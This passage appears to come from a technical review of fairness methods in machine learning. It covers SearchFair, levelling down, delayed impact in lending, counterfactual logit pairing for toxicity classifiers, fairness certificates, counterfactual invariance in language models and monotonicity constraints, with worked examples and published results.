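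The fairer classifier on CelebA came from SearchFair, a procedure by Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg. It penalises the signed difference between the groups instead of its size, so increasing λ moves the model from favouring one group towards favouring the other. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ and must pass through zero. SearchFair trains a model, measures the true gap, adjusts λ and repeats. Its average gaps were at most 7 points on all six datasets. But the procedure does not guarantee accuracy. On a dataset about crime in American communities, its error rate was 32% to 33%, compared with 34% for always giving the same answer.

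Two other remedies take less work. The first is to choose the older methods' other settings by the true gap. When Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg did this, most of the results became about as fair as SearchFair's, though the linear classifiers on CelebA still failed. The second is to change the surrogate. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces the distance d(x) with tanh(c · max(0, d(x))), which cannot exceed 1, and shows on a toy dataset that the result follows the true gap more closely. With any surrogate, anyone who has the decisions and the group labels can easily detect this failure by computing the true gap.

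### Equality by making results worse

The true gap can close without anyone benefiting. In this invented example, a penalty on the difference in error rates is zero for three quite different models:

| Model | Wrong decisions in Group A | Wrong decisions in Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Better for Group B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Worse for Group A | 20% | 20% | 0 |
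| Worse for both groups | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The designer hopes for the model that is better for Group B, and that model would also have the lower ordinary loss. But if no model can get Group B's error rate below 20% with the available data, the most accurate model with equal errors is the one that is worse for Group A.

Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is often the optimal solution when a designer demands equality and otherwise maximises accuracy, because most group measures do not specify how the groups should become equal. They give two broad exceptions, which are that the search may fail to find the most accurate model, or the model may be too simple to treat the groups differently. In the second case, a single rule that suits Group A better than Group B can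 shift towards Group B, which lowers Group B's error rate but raises Group A's.

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found the outcome in the table's last row when they ran existing methods, including penalties, adversarial training and resampling, on CelebA. Averaged over 13 attributes, every one of these methods made the classifiers less accurate for both men and women, and the group that had done better lost more. Researchers who report only overall accuracy and the gap between groups would miss this, because lower accuracy with a smaller gap looks like a normal trade-off.

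Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to the capacity of modern networks. A large network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its error rates on them are near zero for both groups, and a penalty on the difference has almost nothing to correct. The inequality appears on new photographs, where the network generalises better for one group than the other. A penalty computed on the training set cannot measure that difference, but it can disturb training enough to make the network worse for everyone. This narrows the gap because a random or constant classifier satisfies equalised odds perfectly. The argument applies only to conditions that a perfect classifier would meet, so it does not extend to demographic parity.

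They recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. When new data is unavailable, they generate images by blending similar photographs inside an image-generating network and add them to the training set. They defined four groups by sex and by whether the person had the attribute in question, then generated images for whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women narrowed from 22.0 points to 12.3, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

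With only two groups and 10,000 training images, the same method raised both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worse-served sex, the latter from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The improvement is small, but a designer who looked only at the gap would have discarded a model that was more accurate for the group it was supposed to help.

A designer can also penalise harm directly. If e_g is the error rate for group g and e⁰_g is the rate under the unpenalised model, one such penalty is

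R = Σ_g max(0, e_g − e⁰_g)

In the table, this is zero for the model that is better for Group B, 0.10 for the one that is worse for Group A, and 0.20 for the one that is worse for both. It would need a smooth surrogate. Zietlow and colleagues' analysis also applies to it, so with a large network the designer would have to estimate the error rates on cases held back from training.

### Networks that learn to detect the group

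Suppose the bank wants equal approval rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the bank would approve members of Group B who just missed the threshold and refuse members of Group A who just passed it. This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate classifier within a given limit on the approval gap has this form. A network that does not receive the group as an input can come close to it only by inferring the group from its other inputs.

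Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether networks do this. They trained networks on 72 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the protected group, using twelve weights for a penalty on the squared gap in mean scores between groups. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to recover the group from its last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a larger penalty weight tended to make the group easier to recover, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the linear classifier's accuracy at identifying men rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

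A network could contain information about a person's sex without using it. To check whether the penalised networks used it, the researchers trained another network with two outputs, a score f for the task and a score g for the person's sex. They then looked for a weighted sum f + a₁g + a₂ that gave the same decisions as a penalised network. The sum matched those decisions about as well as a retrained copy of the penalised network did. Next, they replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex. For the most heavily penalised networks trained to predict attractiveness, this changed about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining from a different random start changed about 7%.

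A network like this one equalizes approval rates by deciding a large share of cases on apparent group membership, which is what the bank set out to prevent. A capable network can do this even when it isn't given the group at the time of the decision.

A network that satisfies the penalty may still break the law. In the United States, a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids using different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues argue that courts judge systematic behaviour, so a network that behaves as if it had different cutoffs for different groups probably breaks the rule in many settings. They note that European law allows more latitude and want American law changed to permit such methods.

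In a smiling task where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive. Even in the clear cases, retrained networks disagree with one another too often to identify a particular person who lost out because of their sex. Changing the training labels instead of adding a penalty produced the same behaviour, with up to 35% of decisions changing. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues do not expect this behaviour from methods that remove the group from the network's representation, at least in the final layer, but they did not test those methods.

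For a designer whose goal is equal rates, they propose making the use of the group explicit. The two-output network needs only one training run, after which the designer can choose a₁ and a₂ to reach a given gap. It cut the gap by 80% on each of eight tasks with sex as the protected group, while the penalty, tried at twelve weights, achieved that reduction on only one task. An explicit group score also lets an auditor see how much the group counts. A designer who thinks the group should not count at all would have to reject both the two-output network and the one trained with the penalty.

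### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A loan can harm the person who receives it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with credit scores. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative, so the expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

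If π(x) is the share of a group with score x and τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to such a person, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People the bank refuses keep their scores. The model also assumes that banks are more cautious than borrowers need to be, so any loan with a positive expected profit raises the borrower's expected score. A bank that only maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's mean score.

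An invented case shows how a fairness condition can do so. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Group A, the disadvantaged group, looks like this:

| Share of Group A | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +35 | +0.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | +5 | −0.5 |
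| 50% | 0.4 | −40 | −2.0 |

In Group B, 80% of people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.4 chance. With no fairness condition, the bank lends to 20% of Group A and 80% of Group B, and Group A's mean score rises by 7 points.

Under demographic parity, the most profitable common lending rate is 50% if Group A makes up 30% of applicants, and Group A's mean score rises by 8.5 points. If Group A makes up only 10%, refusing good borrowers in the much larger Group B costs the bank more than making bad loans in Group A, so the common rate rises to 80% and Group A's mean score falls by 3.5 points. Under equal opportunity, with Group A still at 10%, the bank lends to about 85% of Group A, and the group's mean score falls by 5.6 points.

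Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that both conditions can cause improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is better for the disadvantaged group in general. Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to lend less to that group than it would with no condition. Replacing the condition with a penalty does not avoid the problem, because as λ rises from zero, the lending rates move from the profit-maximising ones to those under the strict condition. Simulations based on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 matched the theory, though they too relied on assumptions about how loans change scores.

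These results assume that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. If it underestimates that chance for Group A, it lends too little to the group, and a fairness condition that increases lending is more likely to help. People who adopt the penalty because they distrust the bank's data therefore have less reason to worry about overlending. The model also covers only one round of lending, and in its basic form a refusal does not harm the applicant.

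The more direct remedy is to maximise Δμ for the disadvantaged group, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 50% of Group A however large the group was, provided the limit allowed it. This remedy requires a reliable model of how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm, ELF, that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level the user sets. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate these effects from data on the outcomes of earlier decisions. A bank starting out would have no such data, and would have to make some of the risky loans to get it.

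### Conditions that cannot all hold

Some designers respond to these failures by adding more conditions, but the conditions can conflict. For example, demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when the groups have different base rates (shares of positive labels). Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) and Chouldechova (2016) found a similar conflict that does not involve demographic parity.

Let p be a group's base rate, t its true positive rate, u its false positive rate and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. Approved applicants who repay make up pt of the group, and approved applicants who default make up (1 − p)u. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants is therefore (1 − p)u / pt, which must equal (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

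u = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

Suppose two groups have the same t (the share of creditworthy people who get loans) and the same v (the share of borrowers who repay), but different p (the share of people who are creditworthy). Then they must have different false positive rates u (the share of people who would default who get loans), unless nobody who gets a loan defaults or no creditworthy person gets one. For example, if p is 50% in one group and 40% in the other, and t and v are both 80% in each group, the false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%.

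*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) examines a related conflict for calibrated scores, meaning that in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. It keeps calibration but relaxes equalised odds, requiring only that a weighted sum of false-positive and false-negative rates be equal across groups. For calibrated classifiers, a higher sum means that both error rates are higher. If each group already has the best classifier available, the only way to equalise the sums is to make the better-served group's classifier worse, which is levelling down again.

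*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that the impossibility depends on demanding exact equality. It finds that if designers accept a small margin between groups, many models can meet three fairness conditions together, even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

The formula above shows roughly when the reply holds. Suppose the designer allows a difference of five points in each rate. With base rates of 50% and 40%, Group A could have t = 77.5% and v = 82.5%, and Group B could have t = 82.5% and v = 77.5%. The false positive rates are then 16.4% and 16.0%, well within the margin. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the same values of t and v give false positive rates of 24.7% and 16.0%, which differ by more than five points. A more accurate model, with t and v centred on 90% instead of 80%, would bring the false positive rates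 back within the margin, at 10.6% and 8.8%. A bank can therefore ignore the conflict in practice when its groups have similar repayment rates or its predictions are very good, but it will have to choose between the conditions when the repayment rates are far apart and repayment is hard to predict.

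## Penalties on pairs of cases that should be treated alike

Equal approval rates across groups do not limit how a bank treats any one applicant. A bank could equalise its rates by lending to the most creditworthy members of Group A and the least creditworthy members of Group B. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. The paper instead proposes a condition on how individuals are treated, based on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike.

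### Similarity as a distance

The formal version needs a distance d(x, x′), a number from 0 to 1 for how much two applicants differ in the respects that matter for the decision. If f(x) is the probability that the bank approves applicant x, then every pair of applicants must satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. An ordinary approval threshold violates it, because two nearly identical people on either side of the threshold have chances of 0 and 1, so the bank has to make some decisions at random. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, but it is useless to the bank. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule with the lowest loss among those that meet the condition. They treat it as a constraint.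 A designer who preferred a penalty could charge for the excess:

R = average over pairs of max(0, |f(x) − f(x′)| − d(x, x′))

Neither version specifies who should be treated alike until somebody supplies the distance d. For example, the bank may treat otherwise similar people from different neighbourhoods differently only if the distance takes account of postcodes. Choosing the distance is therefore where the moral judgement is made, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the assumption that a suitable one is available is among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Machine learning might help to estimate distances within a group, but they think comparisons between groups may need human insight. A panel of experts could judge pairs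 directly, but 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, and Dwork and colleagues leave open how few judgements would be enough.

Some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Dwork and colleagues interpret this as adjusting the distance between students, on the view that raw scores miss potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped. The adjustment puts the strongest students in the disadvantaged group close to the strongest students elsewhere. An office that uses raw scores and one that uses adjusted scores can both claim to treat like cases alike, but they will admit different students.

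The distance also limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the average distance that members of one group would have to move for the two distributions to match. Suppose d is the difference between two applicants' credit scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and Group B's scores have the same distribution as Group A's but are 0.2 lower. The bank can then satisfy the condition with a gap of up to 20 percentage points. Treating similar individuals similarly guarantees demographic parity only when the chosen distance places the groups close together.

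### Swapping identity words

A designer can list only the pairs of inputs whose distance should be zero, rather than define a distance between every pair. The two inputs in each listed pair, called a counterfactual pair, differ only in a feature the designer considers morally irrelevant, such as the group a sentence names.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to classifiers that flag toxic comments in online discussions. The paper's ordinary model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" occur relatively often in comments labelled toxic, so a model can fit the labels by treating the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

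Their penalty, counterfactual logit pairing, uses a number that the network computes just before its final answer. This number, the logit g(x), can take any value, and a squashing function σ then turns it into a probability:

f(x) = σ(g(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

For each training comment that contains an identity word, the procedure has four steps:

1. Replace each identity word with another one drawn at random from a list, to make a swapped comment x′.
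2. Run both versions through the network and record the logits g(x) and g(x′).
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the original comment, using its label.
4. Add λ times the absolute difference between the two logits.

The full objective is

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

In the example above, the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, so at λ = 1 the pair adds 7.8 to the loss. Comparing logits rather than probabilities matters when the model is confident, because the squashing function is nearly flat at both ends. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999 differ by only 0.019 as probabilities but by 3.0 as logits. As with the absolute gap between group means, the pressure to bring the two logits together does not weaken as the gap shrinks. The penalty does not require a label for the swapped comment.

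### The toxicity experiment

Garg and colleagues compared the penalty with two other methods, masking and augmentation. Masking, which they call blindness, replaces every identity word with the same placeholder, so the model's input shows that a comment mentions some group but not which one. Augmentation adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped to the training data and gives each copy the original's label.

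They trained convolutional neural networks on a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training and kept the other 15 for testing, of which 12 were single words and three were two-word terms. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. To measure fairness, they took short comments from a different internet forum, where identity terms were more common, and swapped the terms in each one. They then calculated the average gap, which is the mean absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for a comment and its swapped versions.

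| Method | Non-toxic comments, training words | Non-toxic comments, held-out words | Toxic comments, training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

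At λ = 1 the penalty removed 95% of the gap on non-toxic comments. Augmentation removed less than a tenth of it, and on non-toxic sentences built from templates it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. One likely reason is that the augmented objective trains the model to fit each copy's label but doesn't compare the two scores. The augmented model still gave the "gay" sentence a score of 0.82 and the "straight" sentence 0.11.

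Masking reduces the gap to zero by construction, but the equal scores can still be wrong. The masked model scored both sentences at 0.61, so it would flag both as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5. This is levelling down, since "Some people are straight" had scored 0.02 before masking. With the penalty at λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14, so a moderator using that model would leave both up.

None of the methods changed overall performance much. Garg and colleagues measured it with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, and every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964. But they computed AUC on the Wikipedia comments, where identity terms are rarer than on the forum, so a model could get much worse at judging comments about groups without noticeably changing its AUC.

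The penalty reduced the gap much less for words outside the training list, from 0.091 to 0.076 at best. The models had therefore mostly learned to treat the listed words alike rather than identity words in general, so a designer has to name the groups in advance.

Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, tried to lengthen the list of word pairs automatically. They started from ten known pairs, looked up words used in similar contexts, and kept new pairs whose two words had enough neighbours in common. They also added a second penalty, on the difference between a comment and its masked version. On a toxic-comment dataset, the average gap fell from 0.0084 to 0.0057 with the original pairs and to 0.0008 with the longer list. They measured the gap with the same longer list, so the result does not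 show that the model treats unlisted words fairly. Their examples of further pairs include father–mother, guy–wife and trump–obama, but the fact that two politicians' names are used in similar contexts does not show that comments about them ought to get the same score.

Overall accuracy in this experiment rose slightly, from 91.7% to 92.5%, but accuracy on toxic comments fell from 83% to 73%. The drop doesn't show in the overall figure because roughly nine in ten test comments are non-toxic. Augmentation with the longer list worked better than it had for Garg and colleagues. It cut the gap to 0.0045, and accuracy on toxic comments rose to 85%.

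### Pairs that should get different scores

Some of the lost accuracy comes from pairs that are not really alike. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A model that must give both sentences the same score has to either flag the harmless one or let the insult through, and letting the insult through harms the people the designer wanted to protect.

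To see how much asymmetric pairs mattered, Garg and colleagues compared the λ = 5 model with the ordinary one on toxic comments that contained identity words. The penalised model missed 83 comments that the ordinary model had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterparts, while none of the 20 did. Garg and colleagues conclude that asymmetric pairs explain a large part of the loss, but 27 is only about a third of the 83, and the other 56 need some other explanation. The penalty also had a mixed effect on equalised odds, roughly halving the gap in true negative rates between identity terms but widening the gap in true positive rates from 0.082 to 0.112.

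A possible remedy is to apply the penalty only where the pairs are likely to be symmetric. Garg and colleagues reasoned that this holds for most non-toxic comments, since replacing the group in a harmless sentence usually leaves it harmless. Exceptions include a non-toxic comment about "black power", which becomes a comment about "white power". They trained a version with the penalty on non-toxic comments alone, hoping that it would still distinguish between groups in toxic ones, but the gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as far as with the full penalty.

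The cause was in the network's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. The average cosine between the embeddings of two identity words (1 means they point in the same direction) was 0.25 in the ordinary model, 0.87 with the full penalty at λ = 5, and 0.81 with the restricted penalty at the same weight. The network had equalised the scores on non-toxic comments by making the identity words nearly interchangeable. It uses the same embeddings for toxic comments, so the words were nearly interchangeable there too.

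Changing the training data can have a similarly uneven effect. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), models trained on counterfactual examples became fairer on the non-toxic class but did worse on the toxic class.

### Certificates and what they cover

Logit pairing penalises a sample of pairs, and a small average gap does not rule out a large one somewhere. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, aim for a guarantee that covers every possible input. They work with tables of personal records and separate each person's sensitive feature s, such as gender, from all the other features x. A model is individually fair in their sense if

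f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and every pair of values s₁, s₂

It is difficult to prove that a finished network is fair. In an earlier study of 25 classifiers, a verification program found 19 unfair and could not decide on the other six. Zhang and Sun instead prove fairness first. They begin with a network whose weights are close to zero, so it barely responds to any input and a verifier can prove it fair. For a network on census data, this took 38 minutes.

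They then train the network in a way that is meant to preserve the property. Each time the algorithm uses a person's record, it keeps the true value of s with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, this is a coin toss. Zhang and Sun choose γ before training so that, on average, the updates do not favour any value of s.

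The researchers tested the method on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. Changing the feature never altered the fair network's decisions on the test cases. An ordinary network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam changed its prediction for 74% of them when the researchers changed their recorded gender, but was no more accurate than the fair network, at 84.4%. Accuracy fell by under one percentage point on average, although on the COMPAS criminal records it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took about 2% longer than usual.

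The proof is weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. It shows that an update preserves fairness in expectation, relies on an approximation for small steps, and limits the chance of a larger deviation without excluding it. Withholding s from the network is a much simpler way to satisfy the definition exactly. Zhang and Sun do not include such a network in their comparison. But a model without s can still discriminate through other features that carry the same information, as in Kamishima and colleagues' census example. Dwork and colleagues list such discrimination among the practices that a well-chosen distance should prevent.

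The weakness is that the definition builds its pairs by flipping only the sensitive feature. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses this simple flip as a baseline and notes that it leaves unchanged every feature that depends on the sensitive one. Suppose a woman earns £30,000 and would have earned £35,000 as a man because employers in her field pay women less. A simple flip pairs her with a man on £30,000, whereas a causal version pairs her with a man on £35,000, and the bank must then treat her as it would treat him. The same disagreement arises over adjusted test scores. The causal version also needs a model of what gender affects. The 2026 framework learns this model from data, and so treats its check that the pairs are causally consistent as a practical proxy.

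Text classifiers are even harder to certify. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports that a small network for detecting toxicity was 95% accurate but scored only 50% on fairness under formal verification, which examined replacements of toxic terms with closely related words.

### Pairs of prompts for language models

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the pairing idea to language models that answer questions in free text, and so do not produce a single score to compare. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. Another language model sorted the pairs under a policy that the researchers had written with domain experts. Under the policy, the difference should not affect the answer in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking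 instructions. It should affect the answer in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable in the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date.

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences between answers. Demir and colleagues gave a reward model the same answers under both prompts of a pair. The reward model scored the answers higher under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74%.

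A constant preference of this kind has no effect on their training method, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the size of the preference depended on which prompt an answer was written for. When scored under the white prompt, answers written for it gained 0.33 points, while answers written for the black prompt gained only 0.15. The reward model therefore favoured answers tailored to the group, and training on its scores teaches a model to tailor its answers.

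The closest relative of logit pairing among their remedies is response matching. Let q_t be the model's probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which can be part of a word) at position t under one prompt, and q′_t the probabilities under the other prompt given the same answer so far. The penalty is

λ × average over t of JS(q_t, q′_t)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in place of "she".

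Another remedy compares the quality of answers instead of their wording. Let y be an answer to prompt x and y′ an answer to its counterpart x′. Let r be the reward model's score, and τ a rule that swaps the demographic words in an answer. Training then adds a multiple of

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

The first term compares the scores of answers written for a man with those of answers written for a woman when both are addressed to the woman. The second makes the same comparison when both are addressed to the man. Each comparison uses a single prompt, so a constant preference for one prompt cancels out.

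Demir and colleagues tested these remedies on a model with about four billion parameters, first trained on conversations that did not mention people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. Response matching did well on tests with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, but much less well on free text, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's group into otherwise similar answers. The penalty averages over every position in the answer, so a short insertion probably adds little to it. Comparing swapped answers produced the best free-text results. All the remedies slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

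The free-text results depend on judgments from three language models. Each model received one answer and had to work out how the prompt would read with the other group in it, so none compared the two actual answers.

Demir and colleagues also trained on all three kinds of pair together, applying the swapped-answer penalty only to pairs where the group should not matter. The judges' ratings for pairs where the group should matter held steady, whereas they fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues' restricted penalty had failed at a similar task. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why, but a penalty on the quality of answers pushes a network less strongly to treat identity words as interchangeable.

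## Constraints on the direction in which an input may count

Dwork and colleagues' condition does not specify which of two similar applicants should have the better chance, so it allows the bank to favour the one with the worse repayment record. Wang and Gupta address the direction of such differences, arguing that some ethical principles take the form "this input should never count against a person" and that a designer can impose them as monotonicity constraints.

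### Two duties and a definition

They concentrate on two duties. One is not to penalise good attributes, so a model that scores students should never lower a student's score for having higher grades. The other is to favour the less fortunate, for example by preferring the poorer of two schools that request money for otherwise similar projects. They also suggest that parking fines should rise with the length of the offence, and that an emergency room should choose between otherwise similar patients by treating the one who has waited longer first.

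Let z be the input with a moral direction and x all the other inputs. The model f satisfies the constraint if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0

If f is smooth, this is the same as requiring a slope that is never negative:

∂f/∂z ≥ 0 for every x and z

The designer reverses the inequality for an input that should never help, such as months of overdue payments in a credit score.

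Because the inequality is not strict, a model that ignores z also satisfies it. The constraint therefore prevents a model from disfavouring poorer schools but does not make it favour them. Wang and Gupta mention a strict version, with > in place of ≥, but an advantage of a millionth of a point would satisfy it.

They call the approach deontological because it imposes a rule on how a model may treat a person. They contrast it with consequentialist measures such as demographic parity, which judge a model by its overall results for groups. They also refer to prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for considerations that always count in favour of an act but other duties can outweigh. The term fits because a monotone input can never count against a person, but other inputs can outweigh it.

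The two duties can conflict over a single input. If a bank regards income as a good attribute, a higher income must never lower an applicant's score. If it wants to favour the less fortunate, a higher income must never raise the score. Only a model that ignores income satisfies both constraints, so the bank has to choose between the duties before training.

### How training enforces the constraint

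Wang and Gupta used generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

f(x) = c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_D(x_D)

Each curve consists of straight segments joining 20 points. The horizontal positions of the points are fixed, and training adjusts their heights β₁ to β₂₀. Changing one input affects only its own curve, so the model is monotone in that input exactly when

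β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ … ≤ β₂₀

These 19 inequalities cover every possible applicant, including combinations of inputs that nobody in the training data had.

Each training step first adjusts the heights to reduce the loss, ignoring the constraint. If a constrained curve now falls anywhere, the step then replaces the heights with the nearest ones that satisfy the inequalities, an operation called projection. For example, if the adjustment produces heights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the nearest non-falling heights are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The model satisfies the constraint at the end of every step, so the finished model does too.

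### Three experiments

Wang and Gupta tested the method on three public datasets. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Inputs | Constraints | Test result without constraints | Test result with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% accuracy |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% accuracy |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% accuracy |
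| School funding | 2 | 2 | 0.517 AUC | 0.518 AUC |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | 0.746 AUC | 0.746 AUC |

The first task was to use law students' undergraduate grades and scores on the law school admission test (LSAT) to predict whether they would pass the bar exam. A law school might use such predictions to decide whom to admit. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, an ordinary neural network scored those with a grade average of 2.7 higher than those with 3.5. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, also penalised some students for better results. The models had 19,064 training examples for only two inputs, but some combinations of grades and test scores were rare, and Wang and Gupta suspect that the models overfitted there.

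The constraints removed these penalties, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether they made the predictions worse. In this dataset 94.86% of students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have done about as well as any of those tested. Adding the constraints raised accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, which amounts to about four students in a test set of roughly 5,400.

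The credit data covers 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, and the unconstrained two-input model predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months behind than among people two or three months behind. Constraining the repayment input fixed this with no measurable loss of accuracy. But with all 24 inputs and a constraint on each of the six monthly repayment records, test accuracy fell by 1.16 points. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to "the randomness of the sample", because training accuracy barely changed (from 82.44% to 82.35%). They did not test this explanation, and they report no repeated splits or error bars.

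A rough calculation casts doubt on the idea that the drop is due to chance. The drop amounts to about 70 people in a test set of 6,000. Suppose both models faced the same test set and disagreed about m people, with chance alone deciding which model was right each time. The standard deviation of the net difference would be at most √m, so a difference of 70 would be within two standard deviations only if m were about 1,200 or more. That is a fifth of the test set, which would be a lot of disagreement between two models that differ only in six constraints.

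Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduced performance on the same Taiwanese data, using three programs for gradient-boosted trees. He constrained nine inputs and compared each constrained model with its unconstrained counterpart on the same 9,000 people. AUC fell by 0.8% with one program and 1.2% with the other two, and all three 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. His models and performance measure differed from Wang and Gupta's, and his intervals do not account for variation in the training sample. Still, his results make it likely that at least part of the loss Wang and Gupta saw was real.

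Koklev also tested four other credit datasets. The average loss was 0.1% of AUC on a dataset with three constraints and over 800,000 training loans, and 2.4% on a bankruptcy dataset with 41 constrained inputs and about 7,000 training companies. When he reversed all the constraints, so that, for instance, a higher income could only make an applicant look riskier, the average loss for one program rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. The loss is therefore small mainly when the moral direction agrees with the pattern in the data, as it usually does in lending for the duty not to penalise good attributes. A bank that wanted to favour poorer applicants would be imposing one of Koklev's reversed constraints, but he reversed several at once, so his figure probably overstates the loss from reversing one.

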